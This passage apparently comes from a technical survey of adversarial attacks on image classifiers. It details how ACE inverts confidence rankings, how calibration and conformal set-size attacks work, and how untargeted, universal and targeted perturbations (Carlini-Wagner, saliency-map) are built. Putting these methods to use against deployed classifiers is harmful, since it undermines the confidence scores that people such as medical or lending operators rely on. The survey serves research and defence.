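| Correct predictions lowered | 0 | 5 | 995 |
| Wrong predictions raised | 900 | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 0 | 50 | 950 |

The labels are the same in every row, so anyone monitoring accuracy would see 95% throughout. In the last row, though, the system acts alone on 50 pictures and is wrong about all of them. This matters most where procedures depend on the confidence score. In medical imaging, according to *CalCErt* (2026), confidence is often central to the decisions that follow a classification.

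### ACE: turning the ranking upside down

Galil and El-Yaniv designed an attack to produce this last row. They call it ACE, for Attack on Confidence Estimation, and it works on one picture at a time:

1. Get the label that the target classifier gives the picture, and compare it with the true label.
2. On a surrogate network, compute the gradient of that label's probability with respect to every pixel value.
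3. If the label is right, change every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability. If the label is wrong, change it in the direction that raises the probability.
4. Submit the result to the target. If the label has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and try again from the original picture.
5. After 15 failed attempts, leave the picture as it was.

ACE uses a surrogate model to choose the direction of the perturbation. With white-box access, the surrogate is the target itself. In the black-box version, the attacker needs only labels from the target and at most about 16 queries per image, which ACE uses only to keep the predicted label unchanged. Both versions preserve the label, so accuracy stays the same by construction.

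The main black-box test used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks as the surrogate. Against a ResNet50 target, with an L-infinity budget of 0.005, the attack raised the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 69.9 to 436.9, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%.

The network misclassifies about 24% of the pictures. For comparison, its AURC would be 31 if its confidence scores were lower for every mistake than for any correct answer, and 582 if they were higher. If the scores were in random order, the selective risk would be about 24% at every level of coverage, for an AURC of 240.

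| Order of ResNet50's confidence scores | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All mistakes at the bottom | 31 |
| No attack | 69.9 |
| Random | 240 |
| ACE, black-box, budget 0.005 | 436.9 |
| ACE, white-box, budget 0.005 | 555.4 |
| All mistakes at the top | 582 |

A user who trusts the attacked scores therefore does much worse than one who ignores them. ACE came even closer to the limit with white-box access to another network, EfficientNetB0, where almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

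The black-box figure for ResNet50 makes the attack look stronger than it is on other architectures, because the surrogates had the same architecture as the target. On four other architectures, the same budget raised the AURC from between 67 and 90 to between 185 and 237. This seriously damaged the scores, but they still ranked predictions somewhat better than a random order would. It took a budget ten times as large to make them worse than random on all four.

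A budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, but the halving kept the average change to ResNet50's pictures below one level. Galil and El-Yaniv also report that a budget of 0.0005 doubled ResNet50's AURC. An ordinary image file would round away a change that small, about an eighth of a brightness level, so the attacker would have to feed unrounded pixel values directly to the network.

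ACE needs such small changes partly because it doesn't have to push the image across the decision boundary. A misclassification attack fails unless the image crosses it, but ACE does some damage as soon as the model is more confident in one wrong answer than in one right answer. In one of the paper's examples, EfficientNet ends up more confident when it labels a pair of binoculars a tank than when it correctly labels a real tank.

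Better ways of estimating confidence helped only a little. One is a deep ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. For an ensemble of five ResNet50s, an attack with a budget of 0.005 raised the AURC from 63.8 to 279.1 when the surrogates were also ResNet50s, and to 182.1 when they had other architectures. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. For a VGG16 with 30 runs per picture, the AURC rose from 86.1 to 188.9.

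SelectiveNet, which has a separate output for deciding when to abstain, did especially badly under white-box attack. With a ResNet18 inside, it accepted 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.12% of those. The attack raised the error rate at the same coverage to 7.96%, which means that nearly all of the network's mistakes were accepted. The network mislabels 5.17% of all images, and the error rate would be 7.98% if every one of those were accepted. Surprisingly, this attack ignored the abstaining output and targeted the ordinary softmax probability. Targeting the abstaining output did slightly less harm.

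All these measurements assume that the user accepts a given share of the attacked pictures, whatever their scores. If the user had instead set a score threshold beforehand using clean pictures, much of the damage would be extra referrals.

An attacker using ACE also needs to know which predictions are wrong. Benchmarks include the true labels, and an attacker with only a few pictures can label them by eye. For a large-scale attack, Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, though that model may well fail on the same difficult pictures as the target. Some attackers don't need the true labels. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans when its model is confident the borrower will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject".

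### Four calibration attacks

ACE takes one step per picture and aims at the order of the scores. Obadinma and colleagues go after their values, with a search that takes many steps. They define four attacks, all of which must leave the predicted label $k$ unchanged:

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Minimises $p_k - \max_{j \neq k} p_j$, the lead of the top label over the runner-up |
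| Overconfidence | Minimises $1 - p_k$ |
| Maximum miscalibration | Uses the underconfidence attack on correct predictions and the overconfidence attack on wrong ones |
| Random confidence | Draws a random target between $1/K$ and 1 for each picture, then raises or lowers the confidence towards it |

The maximum miscalibration attack has the same aim as ACE and also needs the true labels. The underconfidence attack doesn't need them, because it lowers the confidence of every prediction, correct or not. The random attack does less damage in theory, but it produces plausible-looking confidence scores that are almost meaningless.

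The black-box versions build on Square Attack, a random search that needs the target's scores but not its weights. The attacker changes a square patch at a random position, submits the picture, and keeps the change only if the objective improves and the label stays the same. The white-box versions use PGD. Full gradient steps kept changing the label, so Obadinma and colleagues randomly discarded 95% of each step for the underconfidence attack but only 20% for the overconfidence attack, presumably because only the underconfidence attack moves the picture towards the decision boundary.

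They ran the black-box attacks on 500 test pictures per dataset, with up to 1,000 steps each and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. That is about 13 brightness levels, ten times the budget in ACE's headline result. The networks were versions of ResNet-50, one for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one for German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each cell gives the mean confidence, then the ECE:

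| | CIFAR-100 (88.1% accurate) | Traffic signs (97.2% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.916, 0.052 | 0.980, 0.019 |
| Underconfidence | 0.465, 0.540 | 0.591, 0.396 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996, 0.124 | 0.998, 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502, 0.606 | 0.597, 0.419 |
| Random confidence | 0.514, 0.558 | 0.599, 0.399 |

The underconfidence attack took an average of 74 queries per image on CIFAR-100 and 198 on traffic signs. A vision transformer was no more resistant to it, and its mean confidence fell from 0.882 to 0.404 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.922 to 0.498 on traffic signs.

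The ECE understates the harm of the overconfidence attack, making it look nearly harmless here. If every prediction had a confidence of 100%, the ECE would equal the error rate, which is 0.119 on CIFAR-100 and 0.028 on traffic signs. The attack came close to this limit, so it could hardly raise the ECE any further. On the vision transformer, which had been underconfident about CIFAR-100, the attack even improved the ECE, from 0.064 to 0.043. Yet a wrong answer at nearly 100% confidence passes any threshold an operator is likely to set, and it has little effect on an average over mostly correct predictions.

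The underconfidence attack also transfers to some extent. Images made with PGD to lower a vision transformer's confidence reduced ResNet-50's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.916 to 0.729. Images made with the black-box search lowered it less, to 0.780.

### Lowering is cheaper than raising

In the main experiment, raising the confidence seems to take fewer queries than lowering it. On CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack took an average of 16 queries, against 74 for the underconfidence attack. But most predictions were already close to 100% confidence, which left little room to raise it, and the overconfidence attack's median was a single query.

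For a fairer comparison, Obadinma and colleagues picked out test pictures whose confidence was within one point of 80% or 90%, and tried to move each by ten points in either direction. The table gives the average number of queries for lowering, then for raising:

| | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 6.5, 9.8 | 8.5, 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 9.2, 18.6 | 11.7, 98.5 |
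| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 8.8, 55.8 | 20.0, 883.7 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 16.1, 140.1 | 31.0, 235.3 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in every case. Part of the reason is softmax. A confidence of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the top logit over all the others taken together. Going from 90% down to 80% reduces this lead by 0.8, while going up to 99% increases it by 2.4. No finite lead gives 100%, so the attacks that raised confidence from 90% ended between about 96% and 99%. Starting from 80%, the attacker has to reduce the lead by 0.54 to reach 70% but increase it by 0.81, or 1.5 times as much, to reach 90%.

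On CIFAR-100 pictures starting from 80% confidence, the attack on ResNet-50 needed one and a half times as many queries to raise confidence as to lower it, as softmax predicts. The attack on the vision transformer needed six times as many, so softmax can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps random patches obscure the evidence for a label more easily than they add to it.

### How bad can the calibration get?

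An attack can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) only so far without changing labels. Each prediction has a gap between its confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The ECE can't exceed the average size of these gaps, because grouping predictions into bins can cancel gaps in opposite directions but can't increase their total.

With $K$ labels, the top label's probability is at least $1/K$, so a correct prediction has a gap of at most $1 - 1/K$. A wrong prediction has a gap of at most 1, when its confidence is 100%. If the classifier's accuracy is $q$, then

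$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, $q$ is 0.881 and $K$ is 100, which gives a ceiling of 0.991. The maximum miscalibration attack reached 0.606.

The attack's objective is a likelier cause of the shortfall than the limited number of steps, to which Obadinma and colleagues attribute it. The ECE began to level off at around 500 of the 1,000 steps, so more steps would probably have gained little. The underconfidence attack minimises the lead over the runner-up, so it is finished once two labels tie, at a confidence of about one half. If every correct prediction ended at one half and every wrong one at 100%, the ECE would be $1 - q/2$, or 0.56, where $q$ is the accuracy. The attack reached a slightly higher ECE because other labels can hold some of the probability at a tie.

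On traffic signs, the attack does seem to have had too few steps or too small a budget. It reached only 0.419, while two-way ties would give 0.514 and the ceiling is 0.977.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the objective in *The Confidence Trap*. They study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the accounts in a payment network, where the attacker adds or removes connections. They calculate that an attacker who only lowers confidence can cause a calibration error of at most $q - 1/K$, where $q$ is the classifier's accuracy and $K$ is the number of classes. For the CIFAR-100 network that limit would be 0.871, while the underconfidence attack reached 0.540. The limit rises with accuracy, so this kind of attack can cause a larger calibration error in a more accurate classifier.

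### Below one half

To lower the confidence well below one half, the attacker has to spread the probability over many labels. Dang and colleagues therefore minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and a uniform distribution, which is zero only when all labels are equally probable. When changing a connection flips the label, their attack switches to a second objective that restores the original label. In a comparison on 100 nodes, the new attack succeeded every time and lowered the confidence by 0.36 on average, while the older objective succeeded 76 times and lowered it by 0.29.

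Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, take a similar approach with images. Their attacker minimises a sum of two cross-entropy losses. One is the ordinary loss on the true label, which keeps the answer right, and the other, with weight $\lambda$, measures the distance from a uniform output. At the minimum, the true label has probability

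$$\frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

and leads every other label by $1/(1+\lambda)$. With ten labels and $\lambda = 5$, the true label gets 25% and each of the others 8.3%. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the confidence further but also narrows the lead, and since the search never reaches the exact minimum, more of the labels flip. In the experiments, accuracy fell as $\lambda$ rose.

In one ImageNet example, a ResNet50 correctly labels a picture of a Samoyed, a white dog, with 40.1% confidence. After an attack with a budget of 0.03, the network still labels it a Samoyed, but with 2.3% confidence. Since no other label can have a higher probability, the rest must be spread over at least 43 other labels. An ordinary adversarial attack with the same budget makes the network label the dog an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence.

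The paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, so its measurements deserve less weight than its derivation. It reports that, of the three networks tested, these pictures caused strong underconfidence only in the one they were made on. It also states that overconfidence is easier to cause than underconfidence. This seems to contradict Obadinma and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues compare their attack with PGD, which can change the label, and making a network confident in a wrong answer is different from making it more confident in its original answer.

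*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) extends confidence reduction to models that write answers to questions about images. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attack keeps the written answer byte-for-byte identical and changes only the confidence attached to it. Ways to estimate that confidence include the probability of the generated text, the model's own rating of its answer and small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. None of the methods in the study remained both informative and robust under attacks aimed at it.

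### Enlarging the set of possible answers

Some systems express doubt by returning several labels instead of a percentage. The usual method is conformal prediction, which *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes briefly. The operator takes a set of calibration pictures with known labels, records the score the classifier gives each picture's true label, and chooses a threshold that most of these scores reach. For a new picture, the system returns every label whose score reaches the threshold.

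With 99 calibration pictures and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th highest of the true-label scores. A new picture's true-label score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to them, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the set includes the true label. This guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, but it requires the new picture to be exchangeable with the calibration pictures, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the statistics.

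A bad classifier produces large sets of labels, and large sets are less useful. Cresswell cites evidence that people are more accurate at a task when given smaller sets. Lowering the confidence can enlarge a set without changing the top label. In the road-sign example, the clean picture gets 0.81 for "stop" and 0.18 for "yield", so with a threshold of 0.3 the system returns only "stop". After the attack lowers "stop" to 0.60 and raises "yield" to 0.39, the system returns both.

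Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, designed an attack for this purpose, called OPSA (Optimal Size Attack). The attacker doesn't know the operator's threshold, because it depends on the error rate the operator has chosen. OPSA therefore uses the true label's own score in its place and maximises

$$\sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_k(x') - z_y(x')}{T}\right)$$

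where $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$, $y$ is the true label, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. When $T$ is small, the sum is roughly the number of labels that score at least as high as the true one. Any set that contains the true label must contain all of those as well, whatever the threshold.

Bao and colleagues tested OPSA with a budget of 8/255 and a permitted error rate of 10%. The table gives the average set size for networks trained with TRADES, a method for making classifiers resist attack:

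| | No attack | Ordinary PGD | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.81 | 32.05 | 32.30 |
| mini-ImageNet | 10.91 | 43.19 | 44.12 |

The sets still contained the true label about 90% of the time, but only because Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration pictures the same way as the test pictures. An operator would normally calibrate on clean pictures, so the guarantee would not apply to attacked ones, and the sets could leave out the true label more often.

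Unlike the other image attacks described here, OPSA does not try to preserve the label. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 77.84% to 51.58%, almost as low as the 50.76% under ordinary PGD. An attacker who tries for any wrong label therefore enlarges the prediction sets almost as much as one who uses an attack designed to enlarge them.

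## Untargeted misclassification: any wrong label, but not a random one

In an untargeted attack, the attacker doesn't choose which wrong label the classifier gives, but the label is far from random. After the attack, the classifier usually labels a dog as another breed of dog, and the new label is often one that it had ranked just below the correct one.

### Raising the loss on the true label

The usual untargeted objective, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) states formally, is to maximise the loss on the true label. It doesn't mention any wrong label, but its gradient favours some of them. For the cross-entropy loss,

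$$\nabla(-\log p_y) = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y)$$

where $y$ is the true label. Each wrong label $j$ contributes a direction that raises its logit relative to the true one, in proportion to the probability $p_j$ that the network already gives it. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, derive a version of this formula. They conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at the classes most similar to the true one, which they call its hard-class pairs. (Their version omits the $\nabla z_y$ term, but the weights are the same.)

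In the road-sign example, the classifier gives the clean picture a probability of 0.18 for "yield" and 0.01 for "speed limit". A plain gradient step therefore moves the picture about 12 times as far towards "yield" as towards "speed limit". That raises the probability of "yield", which increases its weight in the next step, and by the time "yield" ties with "stop" the ratio is about 50 to 1. A step that uses only the signs of the gradient would move the picture equally far towards both, but it would still end up labelled "yield", because the logit for "yield" started 2.5 higher than the logit for "speed limit".

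Attackers can also minimise the logit margin directly:

$$z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

The attack succeeds once this value is below zero. Only the highest-scoring wrong label counts at each step, so the search moves toward that label unless another wrong label overtakes it.

The runner-up isn't always the nearest label, though. Suppose the logit of "speed limit" rose by 20 for every unit of $b$ instead of 5. It would then tie with "stop" at $b = 0.20$, closer than the tie with "yield" at $a = 0.30$, yet following either objective would at first move the picture mainly towards "yield". DeepFool, an attack that Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) describe in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, instead treats the boundaries as flat at each step and moves the picture to the closest one. It aims for the smallest change that alters the label, so the picture ends up just across a boundary.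 PGD continues until it has used all its steps, and usually pushes the picture deeper into whichever region it entered first.

### Three meanings of success

To say that an untargeted attack succeeded, researchers have to compare the classifier's new answer with something. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three comparisons in the literature: with the classifier's answer before the attack, with the true label of the altered picture, and with the true label of the original. Suppose the original is a handwritten 7:

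| Answer before | What the altered picture shows | Answer after | Prediction changed? | Wrong for the altered picture? | Wrong for the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | no | yes | no |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | no | yes | yes |

In the top row, the ordinary case, the three meanings agree. They can differ only if the classifier was wrong to begin with or the attacker changed what the picture really shows. Neither happens often with an accurate classifier and a small perturbation, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the three as nearly equivalent in practice. Diochnos and colleagues show that the three aren't equivalent in general. For simple logical rules applied to random bit strings, they sometimes give very different measures of robustness.

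If a study counts every changed prediction as a success, an attack that corrects a classifier's mistake adds to the success rate. Warnecke and Rieck (2026) use this criterion in *Almost for Free*.

Large budgets cause a different problem because they allow changes that alter an image's correct label. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) alter a photograph of a rose hip until it shows something else. A network that resisted every change of that size would still label the image "rose hip", which would be wrong. The usual robustness score would count this as a success, because it measures whether the label stays the same.

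Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered picture, since only this guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake. Under this definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. Of the three definitions, it takes the most work to apply strictly, because someone has to decide what each altered picture shows. Most experimenters instead keep the budget small and assume that the true label hasn't changed.

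### Where the errors land

Hou and colleagues ran an untargeted PGD attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The network labelled more than 40% of the attacked dogs as cats, and more than 40% of the attacked cats as dogs. If the wrong labels were random, each of the nine wrong classes would get about 11%.

ImageNet offers far more ways to be wrong. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, attacked them on one network at a time, and recorded what the other networks made of the results. They collected 289,244 cases in which an altered image fooled a network other than the one it was made on. In 71.1% of these, the wrong label was among the five that the fooled network had ranked highest for the original photograph. One of those five is the correct label, so four wrong labels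 out of 999 accounted for 71% of the errors. Two of them, the second and third choices, accounted for 59.6%. (The paper's text gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 74.6%. The percentages here come from its table.)

They also sorted the errors using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning and from which ImageNet takes its labels. The right-hand column below shows what a random draw from the 999 wrong labels would give:

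| Original shows | Labels in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

The canine figure is the most striking, but it is partly due to the number of dog breeds in ImageNet. Crustaceans deviate more from a random draw, at nearly 60 times the expected rate.

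These figures have limits. The PGD attacks had an L-infinity budget of 38/255, 19 times the budget that got Athalye's cat classified as guacamole. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) describe how they made the images in a companion study, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. They aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class, so the attacks weren't untargeted in the usual sense. They counted an attack as an untargeted success when another network gave a wrong label other than the chosen one.

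In one way this strengthens the finding, since the images were misclassified as similar classes even though the attacker was aiming for other ones. But Ozbulak and colleagues checked the other networks at every step and, for each network, kept the image that fooled it with the smallest perturbation. That procedure selects images that have just crossed a decision boundary, which probably favours the nearest labels.

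Shamsabadi and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring untargeted attacks on the same network that the attacker used. They divided ImageNet's labels into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and attacked 3,000 photographs. BIM, which takes repeated gradient-sign steps, changed ResNet50's label every time, but only 40.5% of the new labels were in a different group. Random wrong labels would have been in a different group about 90% of the time. DeepFool changed 98.3% of the labels, but the new label was in a different group in only 35.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the attacks compared. One would expect this because DeepFool heads for the closest boundary.

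An untargeted attack can also make errors much more common without changing how serious the average error is. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) used photographs in 1,010 classes arranged in a tree of biological descent. They scored each mistake by the number of levels up the tree to the nearest common ancestor of the correct and predicted labels. For one network trained to resist attack, PGD cut accuracy from 31.4% to 12.3%, but the average score per mistake only went from 3.21 to 3.20.

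### One perturbation for every picture

The pattern is different when the attacker uses the same perturbation on every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) build such a perturbation in *Universal adversarial perturbations* by going through a set of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a photograph's label, they add the smallest change that would, then bring the total back within the budget. With an L-infinity budget of 10 brightness levels, a single perturbation changed 77.8% to 93.7% of labels on ImageNet's validation photographs, depending on the network.

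A few labels dominate after the attack, even though each addition takes some photograph to its own nearest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a diagram for a network called GoogLeNet, with an arrow from each original label to the label that most of its images received after the attack. The arrows converged on a small number of labels that nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers hypothesize that these labels occupy large regions of image space, so a push in a fixed direction is likely to end in one of them.

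*FG-UAP* (2022), which presents another method for making universal perturbations, measures this effect as the share of all predictions that go to the most common labels. It reports extremely high shares on every network tested, where any one label would normally get 0.1%. The most common label was also the one the network gave to the perturbation when it was submitted alone as an image. This suggests that the perturbation contains strong evidence for one class, which outweighs whatever is in the photograph. Knowing what the photograph shows helps predict the outcome of an ordinary untargeted attack, but for a universal perturbation it is more useful to classify the perturbation.

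### Random noise and optimised noise

Universal perturbations can also be compared fairly with random noise, because neither depends on the photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried several kinds of perturbation on the CaffeNet network, all with an L2 size of 2,000. That is 4% of the average image's L2 size, or about five brightness levels per value.

| Perturbation of L2 size 2,000 | Labels changed |
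|---|---|
| Random direction | 10% |
| Random direction within a chosen 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

To find the subspace in the middle row, they calculated the shortest route to the boundary for many photographs and kept the 100 directions that best accounted for those routes. A random mixture of these directions is almost four times as effective as ordinary noise. So the boundaries around different photographs must face similar directions, which helps explain why one perturbation can work on nearly all of them.

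Random noise is weak because, in a space of $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length lies along the shortest route to the boundary. It therefore has to be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise would need an L2 size of about 20,000 to change the label of most ImageNet photographs. CaffeNet takes about 150,000 input values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390, and a perturbation calculated for one photograph would need a size of only about 50. Spread evenly over the image, that is about an eighth of a brightness level per value, compared with 5 for the universal perturbation and 50 for random noise.

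An attacker can do better than noise with little optimisation. Warnecke and Rieck optimise a filter of nine numbers, which computes each pixel's change from the pixel and its eight neighbours. They report success rates between 30% and 80% on different networks. In their opening example, the filter turns an eagle into a kite, another bird of prey. They describe the changes as hardly noticeable, but their stated quality limit, a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, would allow an average change of about 25 brightness levels, much more than the other attacks here need.

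At large budgets, noise alone changes many predictions. In their companion study, Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes to the same 19,025 photographs, within the same limit of 38/255. For 9,615 of them, about half, the prediction of at least one of the seven networks changed. Adversarial images made from these photographs also transferred far more often than images made from the rest. Some of the 289,244 transferred errors would therefore probably have happened without any optimisation, so a researcher who reports untargeted success at a budget this large should also report how often plain noise succeeds.

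### Does one dog breed for another count?

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that many untargeted successes on ImageNet are plausible misclassifications, of the kind a network might make anyway. This objection has some force when the labels are nearly synonyms, such as "screen" and "television", but less when they are dog breeds. All seven networks had identified the original breed correctly, so the change to the image caused the mistake, even if a less careful change would have caused it too.

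Whether the mistake matters depends on what the classifier is for. A breed-recognition app fails if it mistakes one hound breed for another, but a system that only has to notice animals on a road still works. A single untargeted success rate doesn't show this difference. On ResNet50, BIM's success rate is 100% if any new label counts, but 40.5% if the new label must fall outside the original label's broad group.

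Some researchers build the stricter criterion into the definition. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls an image a hierarchical adversarial example only if the true label and the wrong one belong to different coarse classes. The commonest CIFAR-10 errors, between cats and dogs, would not qualify if both count as animals. In terms of cost, this goal lies between the untargeted and targeted ones. If $r_{\text{out}}$ is the smallest change that takes the label out of its group, and $t$ is any label outside the group, then

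$$r_{\text{any}} \le r_{\text{out}} \le r_t$$

FilterFool, the attack that Shamsabadi and colleagues designed, pursues this goal by minimising

$$\sum_{i \in G} \max(z_i, 0) \;-\; \max_{j \notin G} z_j$$

where $G$ is the group that contains the original label. The sum pushes down every positive logit in the group, so that a dog doesn't simply become the next most likely dog, and the second term raises the best label outside. FilterFool left the group in at least 99.9% of cases on ResNet50. It isn't bound by the small budgets of BIM or DeepFool, however, because it imitates photo filters that sharpen detail or change the brightness, so the comparison doesn't show what leaving the group costs. A better indication that small perturbations can do it comes from a version of BIM aimed at the label the network considers least likely, which left the group 96.9% of the time.

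Jeanneret and colleagues let the attacker choose how distant the error should be. One attack is limited to wrong labels within a given distance in the tree, another is limited to labels beyond that distance, and a third tries to move the image to a different branch. The branch attack caused the most severe errors but succeeded least often. The attack limited to nearer labels could reduce accuracy more than ordinary PGD if it excluded only the most distant labels. Those labels presumably contribute to the gradient in ordinary PGD even though they offer no realistic way to cause an error.

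Muthukumar and colleagues propose including class distance in the limit on the attacker instead. They measure how far a perturbation moves an image towards real training images of other classes, as a fraction of the distance to them, and call this the perturbation's threat. A weighted version divides the threat by the WordNet distance between the image's label and the other class's label, on a scale from 0 to 1. With their default settings, an attacker moving straight towards an image of the most distant class reaches a threat of 1 halfway there. If the label distance is 0.2, the attacker reaches a threat of 1 after a tenth of the way.

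A high threat in this sense means that the change is close to altering what the image really shows, not that the error is more harmful. The test excludes changes above the limit, so the attacker has little room to turn an English foxhound into an Irish wolfhound and much more room to turn it into a fire truck. The test therefore penalizes a network less for confusing the two hounds than for confusing a hound with a truck.

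In practice, the weighting barely changed the scores. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six networks built to resist attack, with a limit of 16/255. The best of them withstood the attack on 32% of images without the weighting and 31% with it. They infer that the networks can't distinguish distant classes any better than similar ones. But the weighting can only reduce the changes available to the attacker, so it can't lower a network's true score. Yet the measured score fell by a point for three of the six. The researchers had run a standard attack and then cut its perturbations down to fit the limit, instead of searching for the best attack within it. The test may have been too crude to detect a difference.

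## Targeted misclassification: forcing a chosen label

An untargeted attack usually produces a label that the classifier had already ranked near the top. A targeted attacker chooses the label in advance, and it may be one that the classifier ranked last. This rarely stops an attacker who has full access to the network, but it requires a larger change to the image, often one and a half to two times as large as an untargeted attack needs. A chosen label is much harder to produce on a network that the attacker can't inspect, because a perturbation that produces it on one network tends to produce a different label on another.

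### Raising one label above the rest

The simplest targeted objective is $\log p_t$, which Athalye used to get "guacamole". Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,(\nabla z_t - \nabla z_j)$$

where $t$ is the target label. As in the untargeted gradient, each other label $j$ counts in proportion to its current probability. Here the destination is fixed, though, so the weights only decide which rivals the attack pushes down hardest on the way.

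Some of that pushing is wasted. In the road-sign example, an attacker who wants "speed limit" only has to raise $b$ to 0.80. "Yield" stays below "stop" throughout, so the attacker doesn't need to lower it. But "yield" starts with a probability of 0.18, so the first gradient step also lowers $a$, by about 0.18 for every unit it adds to $b$.

Carlini and Wagner use a margin instead, in which only the strongest rival counts:

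$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the attack gains nothing by going beyond a tie for first place. The attacker then looks for the picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\, f(x')$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the margin relative to distortion. If $c$ is very small, the objective is lowest when the picture is left unchanged. If it is very large, the search moves too quickly towards the target and changes the picture more than necessary. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but distortion grew as $c$ increased. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest $c$ that works, in 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per picture.

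They tried seven versions of $f$ on 1,000 digits. Two of them are the same margin, computed once from probabilities and once from logits, and the table shows how often each produced the target label:

| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin between probabilities | 80% | 44% | 18% |
| Margin between logits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A loss based on softmax probabilities works less well as the target gets harder. A distant label starts with a probability near zero, where softmax is almost flat, so the gradient is small. A researcher who had tried only this loss might have concluded that most distant labels could not be reached. Cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, always succeeded, but for a random target it needed about a quarter more distortion than the logit margin.

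### The saliency-map attack

An early targeted attack by Papernot and colleagues works quite differently. It changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone:

1. Compute how much each of the network's outputs would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
2. For every pair of pixels, add up the effect on the target's output ($\alpha$) and the effect on all the other outputs together ($\beta$).
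3. Keep only the pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, and choose the one with the largest value of $-\alpha\beta$.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness, and repeat until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

Papernot and colleagues call the scores in step 3 an adversarial saliency map. They score pairs of pixels because very few single pixels meet both conditions, whereas one pixel in a pair can make up for a small flaw in the other.

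"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" tested a targeted attack on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The attack aimed each of 30,000 digits at all nine wrong labels, for 270,000 attempts, and could change up to 14.5% of the pixels. It produced the target label 97.10% of the time. The successful pictures had 4.02% of their pixels changed on average, about 32 of 784. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

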